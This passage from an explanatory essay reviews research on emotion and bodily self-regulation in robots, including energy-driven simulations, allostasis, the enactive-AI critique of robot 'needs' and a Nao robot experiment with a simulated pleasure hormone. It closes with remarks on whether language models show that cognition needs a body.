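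An extremely simple version without the two routes still learned to respond to the tone. A modified version of the original, which kept the direct route and a reduced form of the route through the cortex, learned a stronger response. The two routes may therefore improve fear conditioning, but an animal's learning to fear a tone isn't evidence that it needs both. Of the group's models, this one deals most directly with what psychologists usually call an emotion, but it concerns pathways in the brain and does not test whether fear depends on regulating a body.

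Lowe, Duran and Ziemke used a dynamic field for the Iowa gambling task. This type of model represents possible choices as points on a continuous field of activity. Activity at one point supports its neighbours and suppresses more distant points, so one peak eventually dominates and the model makes the corresponding choice. A peak can persist after the reason for it has gone, and the model then repeats an old choice. In *A dynamic field theoretic model of Iowa gambling task performance* (2010), they report that a simple model of this kind, combined with learning from reward, reproduced the play of healthy adults.

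Reward learning can reverse a preference without any signal from the body. Suppose a player keeps a running value for deck B, starting at zero, and after each card moves it a fifth of the way (an invented rate) towards the latest result. After eight cards that each pay $100, the value is about $83. If the ninth card pays $100 but carries the $1,250 penalty, the result is −$1,150 and the value drops to about −$163. The player would now prefer any deck with even a small positive value.

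Lowe, Duran and Ziemke present their model as support for the reversal-learning explanation, which Maia and McClelland had put forward against somatic markers. This is awkward for the 2009 argument, which relies heavily on Damasio. A working model shows that players could manage without somatic markers, but not that they do. Still, the group's own simulation made the gambling task weaker evidence that good decisions depend on the body.

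The 2010 paper also compares the card game with the A-not-B test of infants. An adult repeatedly hides a toy in one place and then, in full view, hides it in another, and young infants often still reach for the first place. Both tasks require balancing repetition of a choice that has worked against exploration of alternatives. Lowe, Duran and Ziemke wanted to study the card game next in an embodied setting, where predictions of reward might help a robot change its behaviour. In *Towards a cognitive robotics methodology for reward-based decision-making* (2010), Lowe and Ziemke also modelled the game as a dynamical system, with cognitive robotics in mind.

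### Robots with a metabolism

The energy level in the Khepera experiments was a single number that fell at a steady rate. To make it more realistic, the group worked with researchers in Bristol on microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and release electrons that supply a current. A robot with such cells has to find something for the bacteria to digest and keep part of the cell wet.

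In *Microbial fuel cell driven behavioral dynamics in robot simulations*, Montebelli, Lowe and colleagues (2010) gave a simulated robot a model of these cells and evolved its controller with a genetic algorithm. The evolved robot kept its water and chemical energy at workable levels, and both influenced its choice of behaviour, as the battery had for the Khepera. Some robots acted continuously, while others acted in bursts. The experiment extended the earlier result to a more realistic body with two needs, but it again tested modulation by internal variables without testing emotion.

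The robot in *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy* (Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues, 2010) had an evolved controller and used vision to find two resources in a three-dimensional simulation. It developed regular cycles of activity that the researchers describe as "motivationlike". When they changed its metabolic limits after the controller had evolved, it became worse at anticipating, even when the new limits were much less strict.

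Lowe and colleagues conclude that grounding a robot's motivation in its energy supply is critical to adaptive behaviour and cognition. The result shows that this controller depended on the body it had evolved with. But evolution tends to fit a controller to whatever conditions it meets, so changing the wheel size or camera angle might have done similar damage. To show that the metabolism was critical, the researchers would need to evolve other robots without one and find that those robots anticipated less well.

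A robot that looks after itself also has to be worth building. Vernon (2013), in *Navigating the Mazes of Autonomy and Embodiment in Cognitive Systems*, asks how anyone could get a machine that sets its own goals to do something useful for other people. Kiryazov, Lowe and colleagues, in *From the virtual to the robotic*, planned to study this conflict in a humanoid robot that had to divide its time between working and refuelling. They wanted to adapt WASABI, a model of emotion that Christian Becker-Asano had developed for virtual characters, and connect it to the robot's energy supply. Their plan includes an equation of the kind that the 2009 schema lacks:

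arousal impulse = energy × (work cue × work deficit + fuel cue × fuel deficit)

A cue is a sign that work or fuel is available, and a deficit is how far the robot has fallen behind on either one. Arousal determines whether the robot moves in a relaxed way or in a burst. Suppose all values run from 0 to 1, with a work cue of 0.9, a work deficit of 0.5 and a fuel cue of 0.5. With energy at 0.8 and a fuel deficit of 0.2, the impulse is 0.8 × (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.44. With energy at 0.2 and a fuel deficit of 0.8, it is 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.40) = 0.17. The robot needs fuel more urgently in the second case but is less aroused, so it saves its remaining energy.

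Unlike the fuel-cell simulations, this proposal links an explicit model of emotion to the regulation of a robot's energy. But the designers wrote the equation, so part of the robot's response to its needs comes from them rather than from its own history. The equation also has no term for danger, and the warehouse robot would need one to react to the forklift.

A more recent preprint, *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots*, includes the comparison missing from the Khepera experiment. Its artificial agent, modelled on desert lizards, regulated its temperature alongside its needs for energy, water, safety and mating. It was more efficient and more stable than a control agent without interoception. This is direct evidence that sensing the body helps, but the advantage is hardly surprising on this task, because an agent that cannot sense its own temperature will struggle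 to regulate it. A harder test would use a task other than looking after the body, such as finding a route or learning to recognise an object.

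## How others used, revised and questioned the proposal

Stapleton, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, wanted a "properly embodied" cognitive science, in which the inside of the body matters to thinking as much as its shape and movements. She cited the 2009 paper once, alongside Ziemke's 2008 article, for the view that sensors and motors alone do not make cognition embodied and that roboticists should look to the bodies of living organisms. Ziemke reviewed her article, so it isn't fully independent support.

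Most of her evidence comes from neuroscience, and it goes further than the claim that affect modulates thought. She describes a model of vision by Lisa Feldman Barrett and Moshe Bar. When a person looks at something, a blurred first impression travels quickly to an area at the front of the brain, just above the eyes. This area triggers changes in the body and sends information about them back into the visual pathways. A neighbouring area combines signals from the body with finer visual detail. The brain's prediction of what the object is improves with each pass. A hiker who glimpses a coiled shape on the path would begin to tense before knowing whether it was a snake or a rope, and the tension would influence what the hiker saw.

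The evidence for this model is largely anatomical, so it shows that the connections exist but not how much worse people would see without them. The 2009 schema places interoception at the top level, with feelings, whereas in Barrett and Bar's model interoception influences vision from the first moments of seeing. A designer who accepted their model would therefore have to feed signals from the robot's body into its camera processing as well as its planning.

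### Regulation that looks ahead

In 2009, Ziemke and Lowe mentioned allostasis only in a note. Six years later, Vernon and colleagues wrote that the schema would be more complete if allostatic processes supplemented the homeostatic ones.

Suppose a delivery robot has to keep its motor below 75 °C. The motor is at 50 °C when the robot reaches a ramp that takes ten minutes to climb. Climbing heats the motor by 4 °C a minute, or by 2 °C a minute with a fan running (these figures are invented). A reactive controller turns on the fan at 70 °C. The motor reaches that temperature after five minutes and 75 °C two and a half minutes later, so the robot has to stop on the slope. A predictive controller recognises the ramp and turns on the fan at the bottom, so the motor is only at 70 °C when the robot reaches the top.

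The designer could also fix the reactive controller by lowering its trigger to 55 °C, which would limit the motor to 72.5 °C. But the fan would then run on many short slopes where it wasn't needed. Prediction saves this power if the robot predicts well.

Peter Sterling, a leading advocate of allostasis, describes it as "stability through change". An allostatic controller may itself move the system away from its set point, for example by chilling the motor before the climb, whereas a homeostatic controller treats any such departure as an error. Vernon and colleagues give human pain as an example of allostasis, since people adjust their behaviour before the risk of injury becomes critical.

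They also discuss Anil Seth's theory that emotions depend on the brain's predictions about the body. If the brain predicts a heart rate of 120 and senses 80, it can remove the mismatch by revising the prediction or by speeding up the heart. In the second case, the prediction acts as a set point, which the brain can move whenever it expects something new.

Allostasis complicates the 2009 proposal, in which thought builds on bodily regulation. In Sterling's account, brain areas involved in planning can override error signals from the body, so thought also controls regulation. Vernon and colleagues accept this and call the relationship circular causality, meaning that the parts of a system together produce its overall state, which in turn constrains the parts. The delivery robot's motor temperature affects which route it plans, and the route determines how the robot cools the motor.

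Vernon and colleagues report no experiments and leave open how far engineers could reproduce these processes. The flickering-light robot of 2009 already had one part of them, because its predictions changed its energy level. But those predictions caused a false energy drain and did not prepare the robot for a real one.

### Whose needs are they?

A robot's battery level matters to the people who want it to finish its work, but it is less clear that it matters to the robot. Ziemke helped develop this objection in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009), published in the same year as the emotion paper. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot of Parisi's with extra inputs for hunger and thirst. These inputs affect its behaviour, but they consider it a metaphor at best to say that the robot wants to drink. They think an outside observer supplies the meaning of "thirst". In their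 view, adding a special "value system" doesn't help, because it only makes the path from sensors to motors more complicated.

They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas to explain how an organism differs from a robot. A robot with a flat battery is still the same robot and someone can recharge it later, but an organism exists only while it keeps itself going, so its existence is always at stake.

The robot lacks what Froese and Ziemke call constitutive autonomy. A system has this property if its own processes continually produce and sustain the system under conditions that tend to destroy it. In a living cell, for example, a network of chemical reactions builds the membrane, and the membrane stops the network from dispersing.

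This property alone provides a crude standard, by which anything that doesn't destroy the cell is good for it. Froese and Ziemke add Ezequiel Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity to explain why some situations are worse than others. An adaptive system can detect that it is heading towards the limits of its survival and change course.

Froese and Ziemke argue that a system needs both properties before anything can have meaning for it. Other researchers had proposed that a robot on a table would count as cognitive if it kept moving without falling off. Froese and Ziemke imagine an experimenter adding a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. Crossing the middle would then count as a failure, but it would make no difference to the robot.

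The objection also applies to the group's Khepera simulations. Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke decided what counted as energy and rewarded robots for having it. Froese and Ziemke regard a limit set by an evolutionary algorithm as external too. Real microbial fuel cells wouldn't remove the problem, because the bacteria maintain themselves but not the robot's wheels or controller.

To meet this standard, engineers would have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself. Froese and Ziemke call this the "hard problem" of enactive AI because the requirement appears to rule out both direct design and artificial evolution. They expect a solution to have a practical benefit, since a system that maintained its whole organization would also maintain its regulating mechanism. Ordinary homeostasis protects only certain variables, so a robot that manages its charge perfectly can still fail when its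 charge sensor breaks.

They acknowledge in a note that their argument does not logically establish that a meaningful perspective comes from a metabolism that could fail, and they ask readers to judge the idea by how well it fits the rest of their theory. A critic could reply that a need is any condition that a system monitors and acts to restore. The battery level would then be a real need of the robot's, but the critic would also have to accept that a thermostat needs a warm room.

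Ziemke and Lowe avoid part of this dispute because *On the Role of Emotion in Embodied Cognitive Architectures* uses "enactive" in a broad sense that does not require autopoiesis. Froese and Ziemke also defend simulation as a research method. They write that a model is meant to help explain a phenomenon and need not reproduce it. They compare simulations to thought experiments whose consequences are hard to see without running them. They also accept that researchers can study adaptivity separately by imposing a limit from outside. In *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research*, Cañamero (2019) likewise argues that robots are valuable as models because no single discipline can explain emotion.

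The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a robot with a battery variable has emotions. It has little bearing on whether the variable is useful, because researchers can measure the robot's performance without deciding whose need the variable represents.

### A robot with a pleasure hormone

Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, made such a measurement at the University of Hertfordshire. They compared a robot whose affective state changed how strongly it responded to what it saw with robots whose responsiveness stayed constant. They built on Cañamero's earlier work, so they were testing a similar idea, not the 2009 schema.

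The robot was a Nao, a small humanoid, in a walled arena two metres square. It had simulated needs for energy and hydration, which it met by finding red balls (food) and green balls (drink). Each need had a deficit between 0 and 100 that rose by 0.4 a second, and each "bite" reduced it by 10. The robot "died" if either deficit reached 100. With both deficits starting at 20, a robot that consumed nothing lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

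The robot chose what to do by comparing its motivations to eat and to drink:

motivation = deficit + (deficit × α × cue)

The cue is the apparent size of the largest matching ball in view, or zero if the robot sees none. The factor α determines how strongly the cue increases the robot's motivation. Suppose the robot has a food deficit of 50 and sees no food. It also has a drink deficit of 45 and sees a green ball that gives a cue of 1 (an invented value). If α is 0.1, its motivation to drink is 45 + 4.5 = 49.5, just below its motivation of 50 to eat, so it keeps looking for food. If α is 0.6, its motivation to drink is 45 + 27 = 72, so it goes to the green ball.

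A higher α can therefore make the robot more opportunistic, so that it pursues what it can see even when its other need is greater. It also makes the robot more persistent, so that it keeps eating after hunger is no longer its greatest need.

Lewis and Cañamero fixed α at 0.1, 0.35 or 0.6, or let it vary with the level of a simulated pleasure hormone. The robot released the hormone when a deficit began to fall, such as at the start of a meal. The level then dropped towards a background value, with the gap halving every 3.3 seconds. At the background level α was 0.1, and a single bite raised it to about 0.26.

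They tested each setting ten times in an easy arena and ten times in a difficult one, for up to six minutes a run. They recorded survival, persistence, opportunism and "discomfort", a score that gives extra weight to the more urgent need. For example, deficits of 90 and 10 average 50 but give a discomfort score of 100 − √(10 × 90) = 70. No robot died in the easy arena.

| Setting | Mean discomfort, easy arena | Mean discomfort, difficult arena | Deaths in ten runs, difficult arena |
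|---|---|---|---|
| Low α (0.1) | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 |
| Medium α (0.35) | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 |
| High α (0.6) | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 |
| α follows the hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 |

In the easy arena, the robot could readily see and reach both food and drink. It lost little by finishing a meal before turning to its other need, so the highest α worked best.

In the difficult arena, food and drink were in separate areas, and a box blocked the view between them. With a low α, the robot left each ball before it had consumed enough for the journey to the other area. With a high α, it had the lowest average discomfort but took more risks, because it often attended to its smaller need while the larger one approached the fatal limit. A medium α was safer than a high one because the robot died if either need reached that limit.

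The hormone didn't give the best result in either arena, but it produced persistence close to the medium setting and opportunism close to the low one, a combination that none of the fixed settings produced. The robot released the hormone only while eating or drinking, so the hormone prolonged its meals without making the robot much easier to distract while it searched.

Lewis and Cañamero point out that they had not tuned the hormone for performance. They argue that controlling persistence and opportunism separately makes it easier to adapt a robot to different environments. This is plausible, but they showed only that the two can be controlled separately, not that this helps a robot survive. With only ten runs per setting, chance could easily explain the differences between two, four and five deaths, but it is much less likely to explain the nine deaths at the low setting.

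In another experiment, Lewis and Cañamero made drink scarce, with six food balls and only two drink balls. All the robots had the hormone. When they released it only in response to falling deficits, four out of ten died. When drinking also released a fixed extra amount, regardless of how much the drink helped, one died. When eating released the extra amount instead, three died. Mean discomfort fell from 57.6 to 50.1 with the extra release for drinking and to 52.2 with the extra release for eating. Lewis and Cañamero had not expected extra pleasure from the plentiful food to help.

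They conclude that even pleasure unrelated to a need can help a robot regulate itself. This is awkward for Ziemke and Lowe's view that emotion comes from bodily regulation, because the designers added the bonus by hand and it still seemed to help. A simpler explanation is that extra hormone raises α, since the medium and high settings had already produced less discomfort than the low one. This experiment had no robots with a fixed α, so it can't show whether the timing of the pleasure helped or whether a higher α would have done just as well.

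### Capable systems without bodies

Language models have no body to regulate, but they now do long and difficult intellectual work. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks, largely in software, that models can complete with about 50% success, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and has grown rapidly since.

This is strong evidence that capable cognition does not require bodily regulation. It does not contradict Ziemke and Lowe, who had only called emotion useful. It also does not refute Froese and Ziemke, who hold that cognition requires constitutive autonomy, because they define cognition as making sense of the world from a perspective of one's own. By that definition, a language model has no cognition, and no test of ability could show otherwise. Their claim is about whether anything matters to the system, and it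 leaves open what the system can do.

Language models use their abilities without regulating a body. A defender of the body's importance could still argue that human bodies may have helped the models acquire those abilities, because the models learn from text written by people, whose hunger, fear and pain influenced what they wrote.

The success of language models is much weaker evidence about robots, because a model writing software doesn't have to find a charger or keep a motor cool. A language model controlling a Nao could read the robot's deficits as numbers and plan around them. Researchers could test whether affective modulation would add anything by putting this robot in Lewis and Cañamero's difficult arena and comparing its survival with and without a simulated hormone that changes how strongly it responds to food and drink.
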